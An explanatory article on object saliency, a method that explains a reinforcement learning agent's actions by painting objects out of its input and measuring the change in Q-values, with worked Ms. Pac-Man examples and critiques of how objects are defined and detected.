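# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent's action by removing objects from what it sees

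## What does it mean to explain an action by taking something away?

Object saliency is a method for explaining why an agent trained by reinforcement learning took a particular action. An analyst paints over one object in the image that the agent's neural network receives, runs the network again, and records how much its prediction of future reward changes. A lower prediction suggests that the object counted in favour of the action, and a higher one suggests that it counted against the action. Yuezhang Li, Katia Sycara and Rahul Iyer introduced the method in 2017 for agents that play Atari video games. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of whether the method helped people to follow what such an agent was doing. The underlying idea comes from earlier work on programs that label photographs.

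### The agent and its predictions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player earns points by eating pellets and loses a life by touching a ghost. The reward is the change in the game's score. At one moment in the game, Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction, with a row of pellets to the right and a ghost coming from the left. The agent's *observation*, written s, is what its network receives at this step, here an image of the screen. Its *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action (up, down, left or right) or into probabilities over actions.

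A reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The *discounted return* adds up all rewards from the present step onwards, and shrinks each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount factor also roughly determines how far ahead the agent looks, called its horizon. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. An object whose consequences come well beyond the horizon can have little effect on the return, however much it matters to the game.

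Work on this subject repeatedly uses two predictions of the return. The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the network's prediction of the return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the predicted return if the agent follows its policy from s. Suppose the Q-values at the junction are 8 for right, 5 for up, 4 for down and 1 for left. An agent that always takes the best action goes right, so V(s) = 8. If the policy instead went right with probability 0.7, up with 0.2 and down with 0.1, V(s) would be 0.7·8 + 0.2·5 + 0.1·4 = 7.

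Agents differ in which of these numbers their networks output. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presents the deep Q-network (DQN), built for seven Atari games. The network has one output for each action, so a single *forward pass*, meaning one run from input to output, gives every Q-value. The agent needs no separate policy network because it takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random moves for exploration. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next observation. The Q-values are therefore learned estimates, which can be wrong.

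The estimate is also not in game points, because the network is trained on altered rewards. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which made learning more stable but left the network unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones. Iyer and colleagues dropped this rule for that reason and instead scaled rewards by the largest one in the game.

An actor-critic agent, by contrast, has an "actor" output that gives the probabilities of the actions and a "critic" output that gives V(s). The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) use a single network with one output per action for the actor and one more for the critic. Such a network doesn't compute Q(s,a), so explaining its actions by removal requires comparing some other quantity.

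A still image does not show which way the ghost is moving. DQN therefore receives a *frame stack*, the last four images together, from which the network can infer motion. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues instead receive one image per step and carry a recurrent memory, a set of internal numbers that the network updates at each step. In both designs, if the ghost is erased from only the latest image, the agent may still have information about it from earlier images.

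### Small changes and whole removals

Object saliency gives explanations that are *local* and *post-hoc*. They are local because each explains one choice of action, whereas a global explanation describes the whole policy. They are post-hoc because they are produced for an agent that has finished training, whether or not its policy is readable in itself. The result is usually a *saliency map*, a picture in which each region or object is shaded by its score. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain agents' actions. Fifteen of them rely on attention modules, which generally have to be part of the network before training starts. The two main methods for an agent that is already trained are using gradients (seven works) and altering the input (ten works, three of which alter whole objects).

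The gradient route also began with image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a label. That score is a highly non-linear function of the image, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. Iyer and colleagues carried the step over to Q-values. For an observation s′ that differs only slightly from s,

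Q(s′,a) ≈ Q(s,a) + Σᵢ gᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂Q(s,a)/∂sᵢ

and i runs over the pixels. A gᵢ of large magnitude marks a pixel where a slight nudge moves the prediction a good deal. One backward pass through the network delivers all the gᵢ together, which makes the method very cheap.

The trouble lies in "slight". Suppose that the Q-value of going right drops by 2 when a ghost is in view, and that half the ghost's normal brightness is enough to produce the whole drop. Write x for the ghost's brightness, with 0 for the black background and 1 for normal. Then

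Q(s, right) = 10 − 2·min(2x, 1)

At x = 1 the Q-value is 8, and making the ghost slightly dimmer or brighter doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the ghost blank. Painting the ghost out raises the Q-value to 10. Both results are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a barely perceptible change in brightness, which few people would think to ask about. A prediction can also be very sensitive to a small change in some pixels but barely change when the whole object is removed.

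Removal makes a finite change. Write s_o for the *masked observation*, the observation after somebody has painted over object o. The *object score* is then

w_o = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

which is 8 − 10 = −2 for the ghost. The two routes are closely related. If Q were exactly linear between s and s_o, the score would equal Σᵢ gᵢ(sᵢ − s_o,ᵢ), the gradient at each pixel times the change made there. Greydanus and colleagues describe their own form of removal along these lines, as an approximate gradient in one chosen direction. They hypothesise that this is why their maps are easier to read. An unconstrained gradient can point towards images that no game would ever draw, whereas a person picks the direction of a removal because it means something.

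That account is plausible, but the judgement that the maps are better is based largely on looking at them. The corresponding claim by Iyer and colleagues has the same basis. They compare two maps of one Ms. Pac-Man scene in which the agent goes right. The pixel map shows a vague region of influence, while the object map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pellets along the path to the right.

### Where removal comes from

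The classic demonstration is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the photograph, ran the classifier at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct label. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

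In another of their photographs, of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network does not show that the output depends on it, which is a reason to measure the output instead. When the pomeranian's face disappeared, a probability fell and the top answer changed. These two effects need not occur together. An agent's Q-value, for example, can fall a long way without any change of action.

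Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found the same principle at work in 26 existing methods. Three choices specify any such method:

1. how it removes a feature from the input;
2. which behaviour of the model it observes, such as a prediction or an error;
3. how it summarises the influence of each feature, for instance by removing features one at a time, or by averaging over many combinations, as Shapley values do.

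The scheme requires an input that is already divided into features. The columns of a table provide this division, but someone has to choose how to divide an image, and object saliency differs from related methods mainly in that choice.

| | Part removed | What replaces it | Output compared | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | square patch | grey | probability of the correct label | one patch at a time |
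| Greydanus and colleagues | area around a pixel | blurred copy | actor's action scores, or V(s) | one area at a time |
| Iyer and colleagues | detected object | background colour | Q-value of the chosen action | one object at a time |

Covert and colleagues also require that, once a part is removed, the model gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that part. Otherwise some information about the part has survived. The three choices are independent, so a fault in one, such as a badly chosen replacement colour, does not invalidate the rest of the method. The choices still affect the explanation, however. Covert and colleagues explained in 30 different ways a model that predicts income from census data. Methods that replaced the missing feature with a fixed default value gave very different explanations from those that used more realistic substitutes. Painting an object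 in the background colour also substitutes a fixed default, although in a game with a plain black background that default may also be the realistic value.

### The question that a removal answers

Psychologists call this reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person takes away one fact and considers how the outcome would have differed. John Stuart Mill included the same principle among his methods for finding causes and called it the method of difference. Other counterfactual explanations of models start from a different output, such as the agent going left, and search for a small change to the input that would produce it. An object score instead starts from a given change to the input and measures the effect, which may leave the action unchanged.

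Explaining an action this way means asking what the network would have predicted if an object had not been in the picture. This leaves open what would have happened in the game without the object. According to *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an Atari game keeps its true state in 1,024 bits of memory. Painting over a ghost on the screen changes none of those bits, so the ghost is still in the maze and can still catch Ms. Pac-Man.

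In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue that saliency methods edit the image without going through the process by which the game draws its screen, so the network's function may not be well defined for the edited image. Such an image is an *off-distribution input*, meaning that it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may not mean anything. Removing one ghost from the maze is probably harmless if the game often shows such a maze. A maze without Ms. Pac-Man is stranger, and a Q-value for "going right" in it is hard to interpret.

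For an object's score to explain an action, then, a good deal has to hold:

- The image divides into objects that a program can find.
- The *fill*, the pixels put where the object was, removes the object and adds nothing new.
- The Q-value of the chosen action is the right output to compare, rather than its lead over the best alternative (the *action margin*).
- Objects contribute separately enough for removal one at a time, at an affordable number of forward passes.
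- A change in predicted value accounts for what the agent does.
- The scores agree with experiments that alter the game itself.
- People who see the scores understand the agent better than people who do not.

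## How is an object's score computed?

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly wanted to make agents better at Atari games. They gave the network extra input that marked where the objects were, which required a program that could find objects on the screen. This program also let them erase the objects one at a time and see how the Q-values changed.

### The procedure

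For one action in one observation, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the observation s and note the action a with the highest Q-value.
2. Find the objects. Li and colleagues made a small template image of each kind of object by hand, then slid it across the screen to look for matching pixels.
3. Paint one object in the background colour, which gives the masked observation s_o.
4. Run the network on s_o and read off the Q-value of a, even if another action now has a higher one.
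5. Subtract to get the object score, w_o = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a).
6. Put the object back, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next object.
7. Shade each object in the picture according to its score.

Li and colleagues used removal because they saw no simple way to take the derivative of a Q-value with respect to an object. An object such as a ghost is either in the picture or not, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Removal avoids this problem and requires only the network's outputs. Computation grows in proportion to the number of objects.

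Li and colleagues do not specify whether they paint the object out of all four images in the frame stack or only the latest. If they change only the latest image, a ghost's score might be close to zero simply because the older images still show the ghost.

Li and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good", meaning that it gives the agent positive future reward, and one with a negative score "bad", because the Q-value rises when the object is removed. Iyer and colleagues use the same subtraction and call the sign of an object's influence its valence.

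Each label applies to one action in one observation, so the same ghost can be "bad" now and "good" a few seconds later, when Ms. Pac-Man has eaten a power pellet and can eat ghosts for points. The labels also depend on the network's predictions, so a ghost that is about to end the game can still have a positive score if training has left the network with a wrong estimate. The phrase "gives positive future reward" is therefore too strong, because a positive score shows only that the prediction is higher with the object in view.

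### A worked example

Suppose that Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor and can go only left or right. A pellet lies to the left and a ghost is coming from the right. There is also a cherry, which is about equally easy to reach either way. The network predicts a return of 10 for going left and 8 for going right, so the agent goes left. Painting over each object in turn gives these results:

| Observation | Q(s, left) | Q(s, right) | Score for "left" |
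|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 | 8 | |
| Cherry removed | 7 | 5 | 10 − 7 = +3 |
| Pellet removed | 7.5 | 8 | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 |
| Ghost removed | 10.5 | 12 | 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 |

The cherry is the most influential object, followed closely by the pellet, and both are "good". The ghost is a little "bad", because the network predicts a slightly higher return from going left when no ghost is in view. A map of this scene would shade the cherry most strongly, the pellet a little less, and the ghost faintly in the opposite direction.

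These scores don't use the Q-values for going right, although the network computes them in the same forward passes. Those values would be used to explain the action if the agent had gone right. The scores for "right" are 8 − 5 = +3 for the cherry, 8 − 8 = 0 for the pellet and 8 − 12 = −4 for the ghost. The ghost is therefore almost invisible in the map for "left" but the most prominent object in the map for "right", even though the network and the screen are the same. The scores for "left" also don't show which action would be best after each removal. The agent would still go left without the cherry, but it would go right if either the pellet or the ghost were removed.

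### A reversed sign

Publications differ in the order of the subtraction, which matters when comparing their maps. *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018), a master's thesis from the same research group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the score as Q(s_o,a) − Q(s,a). With this definition, the cherry, pellet and ghost score −3, −2.5 and +0.5. On a grey scale where larger numbers are lighter, objects that support the action appear dark and those that count against it appear light, which is how Sundar tells readers to interpret the maps.

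A reader who assumes the wrong convention will mistake every object that attracts the agent for a threat, and the shading in published pictures does not always show which convention applies. Sundar was also an author of the 2018 paper by Iyer and colleagues, whose formula has the original order. In a map in that paper, the pellets that the agent heads for are dark. This fits the original order if larger numbers are darker, but it fits Sundar's order if larger numbers are lighter, as on an ordinary grey scale.

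### Two agents, one game

Li and colleagues first used the maps to compare two agents. One was a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less. The other, which they call O-DDQN, was the same kind of network with added *object channels*. These are extra layers of the input image, one for each type of object, with a 1 at every pixel that an object of that type covers and a 0 elsewhere. The channels helped in Ms. Pac-Man, where, after 10 million frames of training, the O-DDQN agent averaged 2,453 points over 50 games and the DDQN agent averaged 2,029.

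Li and colleagues then drew 1,000 observations at random from a game played by a person and had both agents choose an action for each. The agents chose the same action in 98% of them and disagreed in about 20. The paper illustrates three of these disagreements.

In the main example, Ms. Pac-Man is just to the right of a ghost. The human player and the O-DDQN agent both choose to go right, away from the ghost, while the DDQN agent goes left, into it. The DDQN agent's map highlights a pellet on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost itself. The O-DDQN agent's map does highlight the ghost. Li and colleagues conclude that the DDQN agent went left because it had not noticed the ghost.

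In one of the other two examples, a ghost is below Ms. Pac-Man. The DDQN agent goes right and the O-DDQN agent goes up, each towards the pellets that its own map highlights. Li and colleagues regard both choices as reasonable. In the other example, Ms. Pac-Man is in the upper right corner of the maze. The DDQN agent goes down, and its map highlights distant ghosts and pellets. The O-DDQN agent goes right, towards an exit that leads off the edge of the screen and back in on the left. Its map highlights the pellets to the right and along the left edge, from which Li and colleagues infer that the network has learned the rule about the exit.

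An unnoticed ghost is a believable explanation, and a developer would want to know about it, but the two maps could differ for other reasons. Each map shows scores for the action its own agent chose, left for one and right for the other. In the corridor example, the ghost scored −0.5 for one direction and −4 for the other within a single network, so the choice of action could also explain part of the difference between the DDQN and O-DDQN maps. Comparing both agents' scores for the *same* action would have separated the two explanations. Also, if the experimenter paints a ghost out of the picture but leaves the 1s in its object channel, the O-DDQN network still receives the ghost's position. The paper gives no details on whether the channel is changed too.

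The inference about the exit has a similar gap. If the network has learned the rule, pellets on the left edge should matter much more when Ms. Pac-Man is close to the right-hand exit than when it is in the middle of the maze. Li and colleagues do not report that comparison. They write that their examples "prove" that the maps can explain why a model chose an action, but three hand-picked cases are only illustrations, and nobody specified in advance what kind of map would show the explanation to be wrong.

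### Maps in Sundar's thesis

Sundar used the maps for a similar purpose with more agents and games. In Frostbite, for example, the player jumps between rows of ice tiles to build an igloo. In the first of three examples from this game, the agent could jump up or down. The tile with the greatest attraction is in the bottom row, and the agent jumps there. In the second, the influential tile is in the row immediately above, and the agent jumps up. Tiles it has already collected have almost no influence. In the third, the igloo is complete and the agent is walking towards it, and none of the tiles matters much. A person who knows the game would expect all of this, so the maps look sensible but reveal little about the agent that was not already apparent.

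Sundar compared two Ms. Pac-Man agents of different designs. *Rainbow* combines several improvements to DQN. A *Value Prediction Network* (VPN) learns a simplified model of the game that predicts rewards and an abstract version of the next state, and it uses these predictions to plan a few steps ahead. The Rainbow agent's average score was almost double that of the VPN agent. Sundar shows object maps for three frames per agent and reports that, for Rainbow, pellets have a high influence if they are close to Ms. Pac-Man and along the path it is about to take, while everything further away has about the same influence. For the VPN agent, pellets in the direction of travel have a positive influence and those in the opposite direction a negative one, but distant objects also affect the prediction. Sundar found no comparable pattern in the pixel maps of the same agents.

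The evidence does not show that the VPN agent plays worse because irrelevant objects distract it, and Sundar does not go quite that far. Distant objects may matter to an agent that plans ahead, and the two agents differ in architecture and training as well as in score. Six frames are also very few for a game in which an agent makes hundreds of decisions. The observation is a good starting point for a study measuring how influence falls off with distance over many frames.

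Sundar also looked at adversarial noise, which is changes to the pixels that are too faint for a person to notice but make a network change its output. On a frame from the game Freeway, such noise switched the agent's action from up to down. In one example each from Freeway and Space Invaders, the object map changed conspicuously when the noise was added, while the changes in the pixel map were harder to interpret. Sundar suggests that a person or a simple classifier could learn to detect the noise from the object maps. Two examples are too few to show how often this would work, or how often an ordinary frame would be mistaken for a noisy one.

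### From scores to sentences

A map of grey shapes still takes effort to interpret, and both early papers end with the hope of producing sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost". Sundar wrote rules for producing such sentences in Ms. Pac-Man. The program first checks the surrounding walls to list the directions in which Ms. Pac-Man can move. It then considers only objects within 70 pixels, assigns each to one of eight compass directions, and adds up the scores in each direction. It takes the most and least attractive directions and picks from them the objects that most strongly support and oppose the action. Finally, it computes the shortest route through the maze to each of these objects before and after the move, to determine whether Ms. Pac-Man is getting closer, and inserts the results into a fixed template.

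The program runs through these steps twice. The first run uses the change in each object's score between this time step and the next, which Sundar calls reward saliency. The name makes sense because, if γ is close to 1, successive Q-values differ by roughly the reward received in between, so the change in an object's score is roughly what the object contributes to that reward. The second run uses the object scores themselves and produces a closing line labelled "Aggregate". The two runs can give different explanations. In one example, Ms. Pac-Man's action is "Downright". The first part of the text attributes this to a pellet on the right, and the aggregate line attributes it to a pellet below.

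The signs are inconsistent here too. The printed algorithm selects the supporting direction by its largest total but the supporting object by its most negative score, and no single sign convention makes both choices correct. The error may be only in the write-up, but it is a good reason to test such a program on a scene with known scores before trusting the sentences it produces.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, developed the idea further. They too subtract in the reversed order, Q(s_o,a) − Q(s,a), and they begin from what the score of each kind of object ought to be under the rules of the game:

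| Object | Effect in the game | Expected sign, reversed order | Same expectation, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot, power pellet, cherry | points | negative | positive |
| Edible ghost | points | negative | positive |
| Ordinary ghost | loss of a life | positive | negative |

The program multiplies the scores of everything edible by −1, so that a higher score always means a stronger influence of the expected kind. Within a set distance of Ms. Pac-Man, it keeps up to four ghosts, edible ghosts, cherries and power pellets with the highest positive scores, and at most one dot. It then checks whether Ms. Pac-Man moves as expected relative to each object, towards food and away from ghosts. The program treats expected movements as the reason for the action and unexpected ones as side effects. In one explanation, Ms. Pac-Man moves up to eat a dot and, "as a result", approaches two ghosts.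 If no movement is as expected, the program classes the frame as unexplainable and skips it.

These rules produce fluent text, but they remove the cases where an explanation would be most useful. Suppose that in the corridor example the network had wrongly treated the ghost as an attraction, so that painting it over lowered the Q-value of going left from 10 to 9. In the reversed order, the ghost's score would be −1. The program keeps only positive scores, so it would drop the ghost and mention only the food. A developer would see a sensible agent and miss the fault. Faults can also be missed in the skipped frames, where the agent does nothing the rules can present as reasonable. The sentences reflect the agent's scores only when those scores agree with a person's idea of how to play. They also attribute motives to the agent, such as "wants to eat the edible ghost", when the evidence is a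 difference between two predictions.

The rules skipped more than three quarters of the frames in each game, so Wang and colleagues trained a second neural network to write sentences for those frames. It took five recent screens, five maps of Ms. Pac-Man's position and the latest object scores as input, and was trained on 19,419 sentences that the rules had generated from 30 games. On 2,006 further examples, the best version's wording was fairly close to that of the rules. Sentences with similar wording can still differ in content, however. For one frame, the rules produced a sentence in which Ms. Pac-Man moves up, but the network wrote that it moves left. The network can also produce a confident sentence for a frame that the rules would have skipped, which leaves no rule-based sentence to check it against.

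### Removing objects from newer agents

Since these studies of Atari agents, researchers have continued to remove single objects to explain newer systems, including models that drive cars. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erase each detected object from 210 street scenes and rank the objects by how far each removal shifts the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) delete objects from the input of a driving planner in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They use the change in planned speed and path to check whether the planner's internal attention weights identify the objects that matter. Both studies measure the size of the change in the plan instead of a difference in Q-values, so their scores indicate how influential an object is but not whether it is "good" or "bad".

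## What counts as an object?

The formula for an object score works for any set of pixels, such as a ghost, the left half of a ghost, or a ghost together with the three pellets behind it. The analyst has to divide the screen into objects before computing any scores, and a different division can produce a different explanation of the same action by the same network.

### One row or ten pellets

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man moves right, toward a row of ten pellets followed by a cherry, with a predicted return of 10. Painting over the cherry lowers the prediction to 7, and painting over all ten pellets lowers it to 6. For simplicity, assume that each pellet painted over lowers the prediction by 0.4, whether or not the others are visible.

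| Division of the row | Score of each piece | Score of the cherry | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row of ten pellets | 4 | 3 | the row |
| Two halves of five pellets | 2 | 3 | the cherry |
| Ten single pellets | 0.4 | 3 | the cherry |

With the row of pellets as one object, the map suggests that the agent is mainly after the pellets. Splitting the row in two gives the cherry the highest score, and splitting it into ten makes the pellets almost invisible on the map. In this example the scores of the pieces add up to the score of the row, but with a real network they might not. Shapley values, which average over many combinations of removals, have the same problem, because someone still has to decide which pixels to remove together.

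Dividing each score by the object's area would make the row and the single pellets agree here, but it would also shrink the scores of large objects. For example, a pellet that covers 8 pixels and scores 0.4 would get the same 0.05 per pixel as a cherry that covers 60 pixels and scores 3, even though removing the cherry has a far larger effect. Reporting scores for both the row and its pellets is more informative. The row's score has to be measured by removing the whole row at once, because adding up the pellets' scores, as Sundar's sentence-writing program does for each direction, gives the same number only if the pellets contribute independently.

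### Finding objects with templates

Li and colleagues labelled the objects by hand in 100 randomly chosen screens from each of five games, then tested their template matching on those screens. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 1 in every game. Recall, the share of labelled objects that the program found, was 0.88 in Riverraid, 0.92 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.94 in Space Invaders, and 0.96 in Freeway and Bank Heist.

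An object that the program fails to detect is never painted over, so it has no score. On the map it looks the same as an object with a score of zero, and a reader may conclude that the agent ignores it. In the earlier example of the unnoticed ghost, the second agent's map highlighted the ghost, so the program had probably detected it, but a reader with only one map could not check this. Outlining every detected object on the map would let readers tell the two cases apart. The scores of the other objects remain valid, because the missed object stays in the picture throughout.

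Templates also limit the map to the kinds of object that someone thought to draw, from two in Freeway to six in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Finding objects by segmentation

Sundar instead used a general algorithm that divides an image into regions of similar colour. It links each pixel to its eight neighbours and gives each link a weight, the difference in brightness between the two pixels. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm goes through the links from the smallest difference to the largest, and merges the regions C₁ and C₂ on either side of a link if the difference d satisfies

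d < min(Int(C₁) + k/|C₁|, Int(C₂) + k/|C₂|)

Here |C| is the number of pixels in a region, and Int(C) is the largest difference among the links needed to join the region together. The constant k, which Sundar set to 300, makes small regions easier to merge than large ones. In a colour image, the condition must hold separately for red, green and blue. A last step merges any region of fewer than five pixels into a neighbour.

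Suppose a ghost has a body of 60 pixels in one colour and an eye of 8 pixels that is 30 units brighter. Both regions are uniform, so Int is 0 for each, and with k = 300 the limits are 300/60 = 5 and 300/8 = 37.5. The difference of 30 is above the lower limit, so the eye stays separate and gets its own score. With k = 3,000, the limits would be 50 and 375, and the eye would merge with the body.

The minimum size matters just as much for pellets. A pellet of 4 by 2 pixels remains after the last step, but if the analyst first halves the width and height of the image, the pellet shrinks to two pixels and disappears into the background. Segmentation saves the work of drawing templates, but the result depends on settings that have nothing to do with the agent. The regions are also unlabeled and include walls and floor, so someone still has to pick out and label the ones of interest.

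### Reading objects from the game's memory

For Atari games, researchers can identify objects without analysing images. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) presented *OCAtari*, software that reads the objects from the game's 128 bytes of memory and lists each one's category, position, size and colour. To find out which bytes described the objects, they used a colour-based detector to track objects on the screen while people and programs played, and looked for bytes that changed along with the objects' properties. They also altered bytes one at a time to see how the picture changed.

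The list can track a moving ghost across images, so the analyst can erase it from all four images in a frame stack.

Even when a list of objects is read from memory, someone has to decide what counts as an object. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small elements that the agent can interact with, and they treat mazes and walls as background. They do this partly for convenience, because Ms. Pac-Man does not store its maze in the 128 bytes of memory.

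The same research group has since rewritten more than 45 of the games from scratch. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that supply the object list directly and let an experimenter hide, move or redraw objects, including ladders that the original game does not keep in memory. The new games play much like the old ones but are not exact copies, and the developers warn that trained agents do not transfer directly between the two. Explaining an existing agent therefore still requires the original game.

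### Learned detectors

In most environments, a program can't easily read the objects from memory, so it has to find them in the image. Programs that learn to do this without labelled examples have had mixed results. Delfosse and colleagues compared two of them, SPACE and SPOC, with object lists read from memory on seven Atari games. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 31.5 for SPACE, 77.3 for SPOC and 93.9 for the memory lists.

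Later methods still have trouble with scenes like a maze full of pellets. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that its method can lose extremely small objects in the background and merge neighbouring objects that look alike. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that when models learn from scratch both to divide photographs into parts and to represent those parts, the divisions do not match the objects. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, which *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) calls ill-posed without a precise definition of an object.

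Large segmentation models, trained on millions of outlined objects, do better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) found that they isolate objects well enough to largely achieve what unsupervised methods aimed for. But a person still has to tell such a model what to look for. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) marked the important objects in a handful of frames, then applied two of these models to 26 Atari games. They also set the number of objects for each game: three in Pong, for the ball and two paddles, and only two in Ms. Pac-Man. In half the games, including Ms. Pac-Man, the models did not fully detect the relevant objects. They handled identical copies of an object poorly, and the resulting representations were poorly suited to walls.

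SAM 3, a newer model from Meta, is designed to outline every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) call this task "intrinsically ambiguous" because it is unclear, for instance, whether a mirror includes its frame. Their evaluation therefore uses the answers of three experts and accepts more than one interpretation. When small objects were hard to separate, annotators could outline them as a group, just as ten pellets can be treated as one row.

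Researchers don't yet know how much detection errors affect agents that work with objects. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) names SAM 3 and OCAtari as possible sources of object lists, but assumes perfect detection in its experiments and calls for research on the effect of detection quality.

### Objects that are hard to score

**The agent's own character.** Any list of objects would include Ms. Pac-Man, and painting over the character often changes the prediction a great deal. This doesn't explain why the agent goes right rather than left, because every other object matters through its position relative to Ms. Pac-Man. If erasing the character lowered the Q-values of both directions by 6, the character would rank first for either action without explaining the choice between them. It makes more sense to leave the character out of the ranking,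 or to move it and see how the scores of the other objects change.

Walls and background normally get no importance score, although walls determine where Ms. Pac-Man can go. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on screens with everything except the detected objects blacked out. In Ms. Pac-Man, these agents averaged 5,880 points without seeing the maze, while agents that saw the ordinary screen averaged 3,174. The maze may still have mattered to the agents that couldn't see it, because an agent can memorize a fixed maze.

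Results from Riverraid, where the player flies along a river, support that second reading. Agents scored about 7,900 on the normal game whether or not they could see the background. In a variant with a different river, those that could see the background scored 6,689 and those that could not scored about 2,900. Seeing the river banks evidently helped, but a map restricted to small objects would not show this.

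**The score counter.** OCAtari has a setting that leaves the score and the number of lives off the object list. Delfosse and colleagues note that an agent should in principle be able to ignore these displays. Atrey and colleagues tested whether an agent does so in the game Amidar. Someone looking for faults should keep the counter on the list so that they can check this. It is also unclear how to divide the counter into objects, since erasing the first digit of 1,250 leaves what looks like a score of 250.

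Objects in a game can be hidden from view, as when ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink or objects overlap. OCAtari deliberately keeps hidden ghosts on its object list so that other programs can track them. If a ghost is missing from the latest image, there is nothing to paint over, and editing only that image gives the ghost a score of exactly zero, even if it appears in earlier images. If a ghost is behind another object, painting over the ghost's listed position erases the object in front, so the score reflects that object instead of the ghost.

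### Are objects the right unit?

Whole objects are good units to remove because people describe games in terms of ghosts and pellets, so they can understand a score attached to one. Removing a whole ghost also leaves a maze that the game might really show, unlike removing half a ghost.

Sundar makes a stronger claim, that objects are what matters most to the network itself. The evidence comes from adversarial noise, computed by the fast gradient sign method:

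x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x* is the noisy one, and J is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the action it originally chose. Each pixel changes by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. In the frames Sundar shows from Freeway and Space Invaders, as ε gets smaller, the noise disappears from the background and remains only on particular objects. Sundar concludes that the effects of individual objects can explain the agent's decisions well.

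This result does not follow from the formula. The sign of a gradient is +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, however small that gradient is. Reducing ε from 4 to 1 should make the noise fainter everywhere without moving it off the background. A different version of the method limits the total change over all pixels and puts the noise where the gradients are largest, so lowering that limit does concentrate the noise on fewer pixels. Sundar mentions such limits, and one of them may have produced the pictures, but the printed formula does not include it.

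Even if the noise concentrates on objects, this shows only that the network is sensitive to small changes there. Suppose a network responds to a single bright pixel in a ghost's eye. The noise would fall on the ghost, and painting over the ghost would change the Q-value, but the network would not need to represent a ghost. To test for this, an analyst could separately erase the eye, the rest of the body, and the whole ghost. If erasing the eye alone has the full effect, it is misleading to attribute that effect to "the ghost."

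Other experiments suggest that an agent's categories can differ considerably from a person's. Derstroff and colleagues shifted the picture slightly in ten Atari games without changing how the objects were arranged. A person would see the same scene, but agents that worked from pixels lost 88% of their performance. They were evidently responding to an object at a particular place on the screen rather than to the object itself. In JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues found that redrawing objects without changing how the game works made pixel-based agents fail in several games.

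In Pong, agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. The pixel-based agents that Blüml and colleagues tested won the normal game by the maximum margin of 21 points. When the opponent stopped moving while the ball travelled towards the agent, they lost by about 4 points on average. A high object score for the opponent's paddle would help reveal this fault, but it might mislead a reader into thinking that the agent is reacting to its opponent, when it is using the paddle to estimate where the ball will go.

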